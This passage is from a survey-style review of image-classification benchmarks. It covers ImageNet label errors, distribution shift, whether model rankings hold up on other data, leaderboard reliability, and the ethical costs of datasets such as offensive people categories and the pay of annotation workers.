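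The share of images with several labels depends on how closely annotators look. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to list every visible object, then dropped objects recognisable only by zooming in and guessing from the scene. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) reports several labels for about 16% of the original validation images and 48% of the replicated ones. But those two figures come from different labelling projects, and the paper also quotes a count by Shankar and colleagues that found 30.0% and 34.4%.

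These are some of the scores on the Prague labels, leaving out images with no valid class:

| Model | How it learned | Original labels | New labels | Single-class images whose label changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | ImageNet's training labels | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | ImageNet's training labels | 89.8% | 90.5% | 36.3% |
| SigLIP2-g | Pictures with captions | 86.7% | 89.0% | 42.6% |
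| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% |

The best corrected score is 91.4% on the Prague labels and 98.6% on the labels that Vasudevan and colleagues revised. The second score is probably too high. The first is probably too low, because the Prague annotators are not wildlife experts and nobody checked whether each of EVA-02's answers was defensible. In an earlier test on disputed images, annotators replaced their own answer with GPT-4o's, or added GPT-4o's to it, about half the time. About two-thirds of EVA-02's mistakes are on the 4,150 images where the Prague labels contradict the original ImageNet label. Those mistakes come either from errors EVA-02 learned from ImageNet or from errors in the Prague labels.

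Correcting the labels raises scores most for models that weren't trained on the original ones. On the 625 classes, EVA-02's lead over GPT-4o shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7. Some of that change occurred because Kisel and colleagues counted every answer as right on the 4.3% of images without a valid class. With those images excluded, the full relabelling still raised GPT-5.4's score by 5.1 points, but EVA-02's by only 0.05.

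Datasets of "hard" images have a larger share of wrong labels than ImageNet itself, because their makers select images that good models get wrong, and a good model is more likely to be marked wrong when the label is false. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) traced 5,646 images in one such dataset, ImageNet-Hard, back to ImageNet's validation set. For 39% of them, people who had rechecked the labels had accepted none of the proposed classes, compared with 6% for the whole validation set.

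### Texture, backgrounds and ObjectNet

A model can also match a correct label without recognising the object in the way people do. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that named either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, compared with about 22% for ResNet-50.

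The researchers then repainted ImageNet's training photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose shape over texture about 81% of the time. The network had always been able to use shape, but texture was enough to do well on ImageNet. Much larger models have since narrowed the gap with people. In 2023 Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported that a model with 22 billion parameters chose shape 87% of the time. In the Prague data, EfficientNetV2 still lost 9.8 points on toys, drawings and other imitations, while GPT-5.4 lost 2.3.

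Backgrounds give similar clues. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues pasted objects onto other backgrounds and found that backgrounds chosen to mislead a network could make it misclassify nearly nine in ten objects it had otherwise recognised. More accurate networks depended on backgrounds less, but Vasudevan and colleagues still found such errors in 2022. The network they studied applied the label "dishwasher" to a picture with no dishwasher in it, and eight of the ten training pictures it treated as most similar showed cluttered dishes with the machine out of view.

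Volkov and colleagues measured the effect by cropping every picture tightly around each object. Accuracy fell by 33.5 points for EVA-02 and by 15.7 for Gemma 4, a multimodal language model. Lost context explains only part of the drop, because many crops show small objects that no one would have named first. When they used only the largest object in each image, EVA-02 lost 10.8 points and Gemma 4 lost 5.6.

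ObjectNet, which Barbu, Mayo and colleagues released in 2019, removes many of these clues. Paid workers photographed household objects at home, with the room, the object's position and the camera angle assigned at random. The collection, which is for testing only, has 50,000 pictures in 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. Networks that did well on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet.

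Models with the same ImageNet score can differ widely in how well they recognise ordinary objects. In 2021 Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI compared CLIP, their model trained on images and captions from the web, with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. Both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet CLIP scored 72.3% and the ResNet 32.6%.

Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 18,574 ObjectNet pictures they tested have wrong labels. They took pictures on which two strong models agreed, and measured how much more often the models' shared answer differed from the label on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. This assumes the models are equally reliable on both datasets, which is doubtful because ObjectNet was designed to be harder.

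### What a higher score supports

These findings concern construct validity, the extent to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) distinguish a learning problem, such as ImageNet-1k scored by top-1 accuracy, from a task, such as recognising what is in a photograph. A model raises its ImageNet accuracy by matching more of the labels, whether or not they are correct, so the claim that it has become better at recognising what is in photographs needs further argument.

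Freiesleben and Zezulka divide that argument into steps, each with its own conditions. The score must first hold for new images like ImageNet's, then for other image benchmarks, and finally for image classification in general. The last step requires that the learning problem capture the essentials of the task, the pictures represent their classes, and the scoring rule reflect success.

ImageNet only partly meets those last conditions. It has a lot of dog breeds among its classes for a test of general vision. It includes only pictures that several workers readily agreed on, so it leaves out many unusual examples. The contest's scoring rule can also reward nonsensical guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that the five guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" count as right for a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer". A list that includes the standard schnauzer, the giant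 schnauzer and the Irish terrier counts as wrong if it omits the miniature schnauzer.

They conclude that ImageNet is far more reliable for judging which model is better than for predicting how often a model will be right elsewhere. The relabelling studies mostly agree, since large differences between models remained after every correction. AlexNet is 20 points behind ResNet-50 on both the original labels and ReaL. But when one strong model leads another by less than a point, the lead may come entirely from labelling habits, as Noisy Student's lead over BiT-L did.

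### Why one noisy label per example can be enough

Wrong labels do less harm to a ranking than to a score. Suppose a task has two classes and each label is wrong with probability e, whatever the example. A classifier with true accuracy a then has an expected measured accuracy of

e + (1 − 2e)·a

With 10% of labels wrong, classifiers with true accuracies of 90% and 92% would score 82.0% and 83.6%. Both scores would be at least 8 points too low, and the gap would shrink from 2 points to 1.6, but the better classifier would still score higher.

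The usual remedy for unreliable annotators is to have several people label each example and take the majority label. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, this wastes labels if the aim is to compare models, and collecting one label each for more examples is better. Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt proved this for pairs of two-class classifiers in *Don't Label Twice* (2024).

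For example, suppose that, with a budget of 3,000 labels, two classifiers disagree on 10% of examples, the better one is right in 60% of those disagreements, and each label is right 80% of the time. Only the disagreements affect the comparison.

| | One label each | Three labels each |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Disagreements | 300 | 100 |
| Chance that the final label is right | 80% | 89.6% |
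| Expected lead of the better classifier | 36 | 16 |
| Lead in standard deviations | 2.1 | 1.6 |

The result doesn't depend on the 80% figure. For two close classifiers, the lead in standard deviations is proportional to (2p − 1)·√n, where p is the chance that the final label is right and n is the number of examples. Taking the majority of three labels multiplies 2p − 1 by at most 1.5, but having a third as many examples divides √n by √3, or about 1.73.

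The calculation assumes that wrong labels are equally likely to favour either classifier. Suppose annotators tend to make the same mistakes as the weaker classifier. Of the 300 disagreements, the better classifier is right on 180. If 20% of the labels on those 180 are wrong and the other 120 labels are all correct, the better classifier gets credit for 144 and the weaker one for 156. More examples would make this wrong order look more certain. Taking the majority of three independent labels per example would restore the right order, because the majority would be wrong on only about 10% of the 180.

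If most annotators share the same confusion, as non-experts may about terriers, a majority vote repeats it, and only experts or a better question will help. Some of ImageNet's errors are of this kind. Its training and validation labels came from the same searches and the same yes-or-no check, so networks trained on ImageNet can learn to repeat errors in the validation labels that GPT-4o was not trained to make. The validation labels are therefore a much fairer basis for ranking similar networks than for comparing those networks with language models.

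One label per example is also a poor choice when examples are scarcer than labels. A hospital with 500 scans of a rare disease can't buy more scans, so it can only use a larger budget to get second and third opinions on each one. The result also doesn't apply to measuring absolute accuracy. If 20% of the labels were wrong, a classifier that is right 95% of the time would have a measured accuracy of 77%.

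Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added controlled amounts of label noise to MNIST and trained classifiers on a fixed budget of labels. The more noise they added, the more it helped to label the same digits again instead of labeling new ones.

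## Whether model rankings carry over to other data, 2011 to 2026

The studies that replicated and relabelled ImageNet kept its classes and mostly kept its sources of pictures. Someone choosing a model for other pictures needs to know how far a result on one benchmark holds on other data or tasks. The early evidence on this property, called external validity, was discouraging.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

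In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) took 1,000 images from each of twelve collections, including ImageNet and PASCAL VOC, and trained a simple classifier to tell which collection an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Even with cropped pictures of cars from five of the collections, a classifier was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The car pictures differed between collections; ImageNet, for example, had many racing cars, and Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side.

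They then measured how much such differences matter. They trained a classifier on each of six datasets to find pictures of cars, using 500 pictures with a car and 2,000 without, and tested each classifier on all six. The score is average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the pictures with cars above the rest.

| Training dataset | Score on the same dataset | Average score on the other five |
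|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 57.4% | 34.4% |
| PASCAL VOC | 35.2% | 32.6% |
| MSRC | 68.4% | 26.8% |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9% | 26.7% |
| Average of all six | 53.4% | 27.5% |

The score fell by about half on average. Some of the changes came from differences in how hard the test pictures were. A classifier trained to find people in ImageNet scored 20.7% on ImageNet but 33.9% on the other datasets, because the people in Caltech-101 and MSRC were much easier to find.

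Torralba and Efros pointed out that a drop like the one for cars would move the winner of the PASCAL contest to near the bottom of the table. Their experiment is strong evidence that scores do not carry over to other data. But they used the same method throughout, so they did not test whether rankings carry over, and other methods might have lost just as much.

### From ImageNet to twelve other datasets

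In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) compared 16 convolutional networks with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%. They trained each network on 12 other image datasets, with classes such as foods, aircraft, flowers and textures, to test whether a network that does well on ImageNet is also a good starting point for learning from other datasets.

To average over datasets of different difficulty, they converted each accuracy p to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% counts as much as one from 90% to 93.1%, because both multiply the odds of a correct answer by 1.5. They then calculated the correlation with ImageNet accuracy, which is 1 if the results lie exactly on a rising line and 0 if there is no linear relation.

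| How they trained the networks | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet, new last layer only | 0.99 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet, all layers adjusted | 0.96 |
| From scratch, all 12 datasets | 0.55 |
| From scratch, the five larger datasets | 0.86 |
| From scratch, the seven with under 10,000 images | 0.29 |

Training from scratch separates the effect of a network's design from the effect of what it has learned from ImageNet's pictures. Designs that did better on ImageNet still tended to do better on the larger datasets, but on the small ones the correlation was too weak to be statistically significant.

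The 0.99 correlation also depended on training all the networks on ImageNet in the same way. When the researchers used the versions available for download, the correlation was low and not significant. The developers of some networks had used settings such as label smoothing, which makes a network less certain of each label. These settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, but they affected accuracy on the other datasets about as much as switching from the worst network to the best.

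Training details can change the order of models on ImageNet too. Liao and colleagues cite work from 2018 in which small tweaks raised ResNet-50's accuracy by four points, enough to overtake newer designs meant to improve on it. Rankings of published models therefore partly reflect how well people trained each model.

### Scores before and after a distribution shift

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours to recent neural networks. They scored each model on data like its training data and again on data that differed in some way, mostly without further training on the new data. They then converted the accuracies to positions on a normal curve and fitted a straight line. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the second score that the line accounts for.

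| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | The same ten classes, with pictures from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images, 2016 to 2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained networks | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |
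| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 pictures with random noise | 0.44 |

In the first three rows, a model's score before the shift predicts its score after it almost perfectly, even where accuracy fell a lot. On CIFAR-10, models trained for longer or on more of the same data stayed on the same line relating the two scores. Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, extended the work to more than 60 shifts, including some in question answering, and found a similar line in most cases.

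Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of how this can happen. Suppose the examples of two classes form two round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions, and each classifier separates them with a flat boundary. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the spread of the clouds by γ, and also pushes the centres in a random direction. If Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy to its position on the normal curve, then

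Φ⁻¹(accuracy after) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(accuracy before)

The random push has little effect because, in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to whatever direction a classifier relies on. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 84% accuracy falls to 76% and one with 97.7% falls to 92%, so their ranking stays the same.

The model may also explain why noise breaks the pattern. Random noise adds the same amount of variation to every feature, so classifiers that rely on features that barely differ between pictures lose more accuracy. When the researchers used noise that varied in the same way as the pictures themselves, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

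One exception is a medical dataset in which models must tell whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour. The shifted test data come from a hospital that supplied no training images. Models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals' images scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new hospital's. Their ranking on the original test set would be almost no help in choosing one for the new hospital.

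Sometimes models that score higher before a shift in the data tend to score lower after it. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can cause this negative correlation. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) collects earlier cases, including three language benchmarks with severe shifts. Question-answering data with milder shifts showed the usual positive correlation.

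The line also depends on the models' training data. Networks pretrained on ImageNet followed the same line as the others on satellite images but a different one on wildlife camera images. In a more extreme example, CLIP and the ResNet-101 with the same ImageNet score were almost 40 points apart on ObjectNet. An ImageNet ranking is therefore a better guide when the models were trained on the same data.

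### ImageNot

Most earlier tests of ImageNet rankings reused something from ImageNet, such as its pictures, its classes, its main source (Flickr), its human checking or networks already trained on it. Any of these could have kept the rankings stable. For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset that used none of them and matched ImageNet-1k only in scale, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 examples of each.

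ImageNot's classes are nouns from WordNet that were not ImageNet classes. Its pictures came from LAION-5B, a public collection of more than five billion captioned web images. Each class contains the pictures whose captions were most similar to the noun's dictionary definition, as measured by RoBERTa, a language model trained only on text. Nobody checked the results, so the labels are much noisier than ImageNet's. In a version of Torralba and Efros's game, a network could tell ImageNot pictures from ImageNet pictures 97% of the time.

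Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine designs, from AlexNet to networks of the early 2020s, from scratch on ImageNot. Because they knew which order to expect, they could have kept adjusting a network until it reached its expected rank. To prevent this, they fixed the tuning rules in advance and gave every design the same number of tuning runs.

All nine designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. AlexNet was last on both, with 57% accuracy on ImageNet and about 40% on ImageNot, and EfficientNet V2 was first, with 85% and about 60%. EfficientNet V2 was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets, and the relative gains of the designs in between also matched closely.

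A random order would match in all nine places only once in 362,880 tries, but beating chance is a weak test here because the researchers picked designs that marked notable steps over a decade, and wide gaps are easy to reproduce. Close pairs, such as EfficientNet V2 and ConvNeXt, are a harder test, and the researchers acknowledge that the margins of error of similar models can overlap. ImageNot also still consists of web pictures, which is an important limit given later results on other kinds of image.

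### Hardt's claim about rankings

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt argues that rankings, rather than scores, are "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". On this view, a design that has 85% accuracy on ImageNet but only 60% on ImageNot is not a serious objection to ImageNet, because the benchmark still led researchers to designs that were also better on other data. Hardt does not extend the claim to language models, which learn from different data and usually compete on many tasks at once.

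Hardt worked on ImageNot and co-supervised Miller's thesis, so some of the evidence comes from him and people he has worked with. But Kornblith and colleagues, at Google, found much the same for pretrained networks several years earlier. A more serious problem is that all these studies relied heavily on images from the web.

### Practical image tasks

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, pointed out that all 12 datasets in Kornblith's earlier study came from the web, often through keyword searches like those used for ImageNet. They chose six datasets that people had collected for a practical purpose, four of them from Kaggle contests. For each task, they carefully tuned 19 networks pretrained on ImageNet, whose ImageNet accuracies ranged from 57% to 83%.

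Across all 19 networks, a higher ImageNet accuracy generally went with a better result. Among networks above 70% on ImageNet, there was much less to gain:

| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain per 10 points on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 2.9 points |
| Naming animals in camera-trap pictures | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| Detecting skin cancer | 0.44 | 0.5 |
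| Diagnosing diseased cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Grading eye damage from diabetes | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Classifying land use from satellites | 0.05 | 0.0 |

On the satellite task, nearly every network already scored above 98.5%, so there was little room to improve. Lack of room does not explain the eye damage result, because training on pictures with more varied colours and angles raised that score by about three points, far more than using a network that scored higher on ImageNet did.

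A narrow range of networks can also weaken a correlation, but this is unlikely to be the cause because Kornblith's 16 networks covered a slightly narrower range. The number of classes is also an unlikely cause. CIFAR-10 has only ten, and Fang and colleagues found a strong correlation when they tested it in the same way as the practical tasks. They think the source of the pictures is the most likely explanation. ImageNot can't be used to test this because its pictures also come from the web.

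Much of the ImageNet ranking is irrelevant to these practical tasks, though the results don't reverse it. A hospital that replaced a network with 75% ImageNet accuracy with one at 83% could expect almost no improvement in grading eye damage. On four of the six tasks, a network's average score on the other five predicted its rank significantly better than its ImageNet accuracy did.

### How the choice of tasks changes the winner

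Benchmarks with several tasks usually rank models by average score, so the people who choose the tasks influence the ranking. *The Benchmark Lottery* measured this on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, with results from about 55 models. Across the 70 possible selections of four tasks, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different results for the top three places.

The same paper ranked 32 models on 19 image tasks, which ranged from naming flowers to judging distances in a driving scene. The average Kendall correlation between single-task rankings and the overall ranking was about 0.60. Without ties, a correlation of 0.60 means that 80% of model pairs are in the same order in both rankings. For some tasks, the correlation was negative. On another benchmark, for networks that process long inputs, the overall leader did not come first on any of the five tasks listed.

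These findings contradict Hardt's claim less than they may seem to. Agreement on 80% of pairs is well above the 50% expected by chance, and there is no reason to expect the best network for flowers to be the best for distances. Many of the SuperGLUE models were variants of one design, so a small change in the average could reorder them. But when a benchmark reports only an average, which model ranks first depends on how the benchmark's makers weighted tasks that need different abilities.

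Some researchers now look for small sets of tasks that rank models in the same order as a larger collection, as *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) does for time series. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that randomly chosen tasks could give a rank correlation with the full benchmark as low as 0.54, while tasks of medium difficulty gave at least 0.87.

### Random variation between runs

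Training the same method twice on the same task can produce classifiers with different results, because training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. The paired test for MNIST compares two trained classifiers, so it can't show whether the same method would win if a researcher trained both methods again.

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues measured how much benchmark results vary by chance on five tasks, including CIFAR-10 and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. They changed one source of randomness at a time and trained each model 200 times. The choice of examples for training and testing caused the most variance. The starting weights generally caused less than half as much, and repeating the search for good settings caused about as much as the starting weights.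 The total variation was about as large as the typical gap between one published record and the next.

Suppose method A is truly 0.3 points better than method B, and each method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If a researcher runs each method once, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.42 points, so B will appear better about 24% of the time. If the researcher averages five runs of each, that falls to about 6%. Bouthillier and colleagues suggest claiming an improvement only if the new method is likely enough to beat the old one when each is run once. Oh gives their threshold as 75%, which A would just pass at about 76%.

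They also recommend drawing new training and test sets for each run. This conflicts with the usual practice of sharing one fixed split, which ties results to one draw of examples. The gap between AlexNet and ResNet is far too large for such variation to matter, but it could matter for the many claimed records that beat the previous best by only a few tenths of a point.

### Three checks on ten leaderboards

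In 2026, Oh examined whether ten public leaderboards supported the order of their top models. Oh compared every pair among the top 20 on each, or the top 14 on two of them, and applied three checks to the model with the better average:

- Its average lead, divided by the standard deviation of its leads across tasks, must be more than 0.2. This is the effect size.
- It must win on more than 60% of the tasks.
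- It must stay ahead unless someone removes more than 20% of the tasks, choosing the ones that hurt it most.

For example, suppose a model leads another by 12 points on one task but trails by one point on each of nine others. Its average is 0.3 points higher, so it ranks first. But it fails all three checks, because its effect size is only about 0.07, it wins on 10% of the tasks, and removing the one task it wins reverses the order.

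| Leaderboard | Pairs that failed at least one check |
|---|---|
| Language models, MMLU | 39% |
| Models for pictures and text | 42% |
| Language models, LiveBench | 44% |
| Speech recognition | 46% |
| Video generation | 54% |
| TabArena, three groups of tables | 58% to 61% |
| Time series, absolute error | 62% |
| Time series, squared error | 75% |

Across the ten leaderboards, about 52% of the 1,702 pairs failed at least one check. But five of the leaderboards come from two projects, TabArena and a time-series benchmark. On the other five, 45% of pairs failed, so the finding that more than half fail depends on the tabular and time-series leaderboards.

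The method also exaggerates the problem for TabArena. Oh ranked models by average error, while TabArena uses Elo ratings based on wins. When the task is to predict a number, an average of raw errors gives most weight to datasets with large values, such as prices in dollars. The time-series results show a similar effect. With the same models and datasets, squaring the errors gave extreme datasets more influence and raised the failure rate from 62% to 75%.

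A lead that fails a check may still be real. The model may have the better average because it is much better at a few tasks, and a user who needs those tasks should choose it. But the failures undermine the broader claim that a model is better in general. On MMLU, failures were most common among the top ten models and became less common as Oh included lower-ranked ones. Using all 57 subjects instead of seven did not reduce them.

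Hardt's claim therefore holds best for large differences between models trained on the same data and tested on similar kinds of images. It is much weaker as a claim about which model ranks first. Torralba and Efros had already noted that in the 2010 PASCAL contest, the test Demšar recommended found no significant difference among the top eight methods.

A developer who wants to diagnose cassava leaves can use ImageNet to rule out AlexNet, but needs a test on leaves to choose among the better networks. The winner of the Kaggle cassava contest reported 89.5% for EfficientNet B4, 89.4% for MobileNet and 88.8% for a Vision Transformer, a newer kind of network. MobileNet, a small design for phones, usually ranks well below the other two on ImageNet. The winner's combination of the three reached 91.3%.

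## What the benchmarks cost people and the research agenda

Until about 2019, critics of benchmarks mostly asked whether the scores were right. They then began to ask about the people whose photographs and work had gone into the data, and whether competing for scores had narrowed research. Much of this criticism concerned ImageNet.

### ImageNet's categories of people

ImageNet's makers collected photographs without asking the people in them. They took the category names from WordNet, which, like most dictionaries, includes insults. In 2009 they left out every entry whose definition contained a warning such as "offensive" or "slur", but many insults carried no such warning. The full collection had 2,832 categories of people, which held about 8% of its images.

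*Excavating AI* (2019), by Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, describes how ImageNet labelled photographs of people. A child in sunglasses was in the category "failure, loser", and a woman asleep in an aeroplane seat was in "snob". Other categories were racist or sexual slurs. The images and labels had been online for a decade, but researchers rarely discussed them, because the ImageNet contest used only three classes of people.

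Crawford and Paglen drew attention to the categories by training a classifier on them alone and putting it on a website called ImageNet Roulette. When a visitor uploaded a photograph, the site detected any faces, used the classifier to assign each one a category, and returned the photograph with a box around each face and the label beside it. The labels were often insulting.

A classifier trained only on these categories has to put every face into one of them. The site showed what a developer could get by training on the parts of ImageNet outside the contest's 1,000 classes. It did not show that ordinary ImageNet networks insulted people, since most had learned only those 1,000 classes. Paglen calls the project "a provocation" in *ImageNet Roulette*.

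### What the maintainers removed

In September 2019 ImageNet's maintainers announced that they would delete about half of the images in the people categories. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) explains how they chose the images. Twelve graduate students marked a category as unsafe if its name was offensive, or if it could offend when applied to the wrong person, as religions and sexual orientations can. Crowd workers then rated how easily each remaining category brought a picture to mind, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). "Rock star" scored 4.86 and "hobbyist" 1.20.

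| Categories of people | Number | Images | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 | Delete |
| Safe, but rated below 4 | 1,081 | 443,547 | Keep, but do not train on them |
| Safe, and rated 4 or more | 158 | 133,697 | Keep |

Only about one category in eighteen passed both checks, and some of those are doubtful. "Daughter" scored 5.0, though every woman is a daughter, so the label can't distinguish one woman from another in a photograph. The pictures of mothers mostly show women holding children, because search engines return pictures like that. Yang and colleagues also warned that even if a category's name is "safe", guessing the category from a photograph may not be possible, useful or ethical.

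In a statement quoted by The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen welcomed the deletion as a first step but doubted that cleaning up training data would solve the deeper problems. Deletion also doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) describes another dataset that went offline in June 2019 after press reports about privacy. Copies remained easy to download, and researchers kept publishing results from them.

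### Blurring the faces in ImageNet-1k

The clean-up concerned the full collection, but many people also appear by chance in the contest's pictures of chairs, dogs and beer bottles. Another group that included Li and Deng, who had built ImageNet, looked for these people in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2021). They ran a face detector over 1,431,093 images, had crowd workers correct the results, and found 562,626 faces in 243,198 of the images (17%).

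They then trained and tested 15 networks on the original images, on images with blurred faces, and on images with a grey box over each face. These are some of the top-1 accuracies, averaged over three training runs:

| Network | Original | Blurred | Grey box |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.0% | 55.8% | 55.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 69.0% | 68.9% |
| VGG-13 | 69.9% | 69.3% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.5% | 75.0% | 74.9% |
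| ResNet-152 | 77.9% | 77.3% | 77.0% |
| Average of all 15 | 70.0% | 69.4% | 69.1% |

Blurring lowered top-1 accuracy by an average of 0.7 points and top-5 accuracy by 0.4. The networks stayed in the same order, except that AlexNet and SqueezeNet, which had tied on the original images, were no longer tied. With grey boxes, ResNet-18 and VGG-13, which had been only 0.1 points apart, also swapped places.

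The losses were larger for objects that people hold or wear near the face. Top-5 accuracy fell by 8.9 points for harmonicas and 8.7 for masks. Top-1 accuracy fell by 12.8 points for Eskimo dogs and rose by 16.9 for Siberian huskies, though few of those pictures contain a human face. The two breeds look so alike that the networks' predictions between them were nearly arbitrary, and retraining shifted those predictions toward huskies.

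Blurring a person's face makes them harder to recognise but not anonymous. Someone who knows them may recognise their clothes or build, and a reverse image search can lead back to the original photograph.

### Would the rankings survive without any people?

*Datasets* proposes going further. Since a benchmark is useful mainly for ranking models, its makers can accept changes that lower every score, as long as the ranking stays much the same. It hypothesizes that removing every image with a person in it would hardly affect the ranking, provided the numbers of classes and images stayed the same. This would require many replacement images, since more than half of the images show a face in 106 of the 1,000 classes, and 97.5% do in the groom class.

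Nobody seems to have run exactly this test, though several experiments come close. The blurring study supports the hypothesis for faces, but the rest of each person stayed in the picture. Nine designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot, which has entirely different pictures, but Salaudeen and Hardt did not exclude people from classes such as "batter".

To build *PASS*, Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021) started from 100 million Flickr photographs, kept those with a permissive licence, and removed pictures of people, first with detection programs and then by hand. This left about 1.4 million pictures without labels, which they used to pretrain networks with four methods that need no labels. The methods that did better with ImageNet also tended to do better with PASS. That is encouraging, but they compared only four, and they say that a collection without labels can't replace ImageNet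 as a benchmark.

They also trained a network with labels on a version of ImageNet-1k from which a program had removed pictures containing people. Its accuracy on the ordinary test images was 69.1%, compared with 76.3% after training on the full set. Part of that loss must come from having fewer training pictures. They tested only one supervised network this way, so the result doesn't show whether removing the pictures would change how several networks rank.

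### The people who did the sorting

Crawford and Paglen report that the Mechanical Turk workers who checked ImageNet's pictures sorted an average of 50 images a minute. At 1.2 seconds per image, they could probably spot a cat but not tell apart two breeds of terrier, so the pace may also have contributed to ImageNet's wrong labels.

Their pay is harder to establish. *Datasets* describes their work as what Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri call "ghost work", human labour that users of a finished system never see, but it doesn't report their wages. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks* (2025) lists emotional harm to underpaid data workers among the problems with current benchmarking. This criticism applies to benchmarking in general and doesn't establish what ImageNet paid.

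The early plan for ImageNet called for 1.2 billion judgements. At 50 a minute, those would take roughly 400,000 hours, an average of about eight hours for each of some 49,000 workers. Paying everyone a dollar more an hour would have cost about $400,000, a large sum for a university project but a small one for the companies that later competed on the data. Better terms were possible on a smaller scale, as with PASS, whose manual checkers worked for an annotation company and earned 150% of the minimum wage.

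People also contribute to benchmarks as the subjects of the data. The UCI repository includes medical records of Pima people, a Native American community, and researchers have used these records thousands of times to practice predicting diabetes. *Data and its (dis)contents* draws on a history by Joanna Radin, who found that diabetes and obesity had not fallen significantly in the community as a result of taking part in the original research. Machine-learning researchers did not cause that failure, but they benefited from the records for decades while the community got little in return.

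### More papers on fewer datasets

Shared benchmarks also have drawbacks for research itself. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) studied which datasets researchers used between 2015 and 2020. It found that researchers working on the same task increasingly concentrated on a few datasets, and that the most used datasets across the field came from a small number of elite institutions.

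They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If n datasets have x₁ to xₙ uses, with a mean of x̄, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

G is 0 if every dataset has the same number of uses and approaches 1 if one of many datasets has nearly all of them. Suppose five datasets have 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 uses. The absolute differences between all ordered pairs add up to 500, the mean is 20, and G = 500 / (2 × 25 × 20) = 0.5.

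A high value is not necessarily bad, because researchers can compare results only if they use the same data. Character recognition lacked such shared data before 1959. But relying on the same few datasets can leave everyone's work with the same gaps. For example, the usual image benchmarks consist largely of web photographs, and Fang and colleagues found that progress on them hardly helped with medical images. The few groups whose datasets become standard also gain a large influence over which problems others work on.

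### The argument that benchmarks narrowed the field

Sociologist of science Bernard Koch and his co-author David Peterson use interviews and computational analyses in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) to explain why so much AI research came to consist of building larger deep neural networks. They call the result an "epistemic monoculture", by analogy with a farm that grows a single crop.

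Benchmarks let AI researchers judge work quickly by a single standard, usually accuracy, whereas most sciences judge it slowly by several, through peer review and citation. Deep networks do well under this system because more data and computing reliably raise their scores. Koch and Peterson argue that if only a record score leads to a prestigious publication, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods, not innovating new ones". They think this pressure partly explains why support vector machines, boosting and Bayesian networks declined rapidly after about 2014. They also think it held back work on explaining models' decisions, on ethical harms and on energy use.

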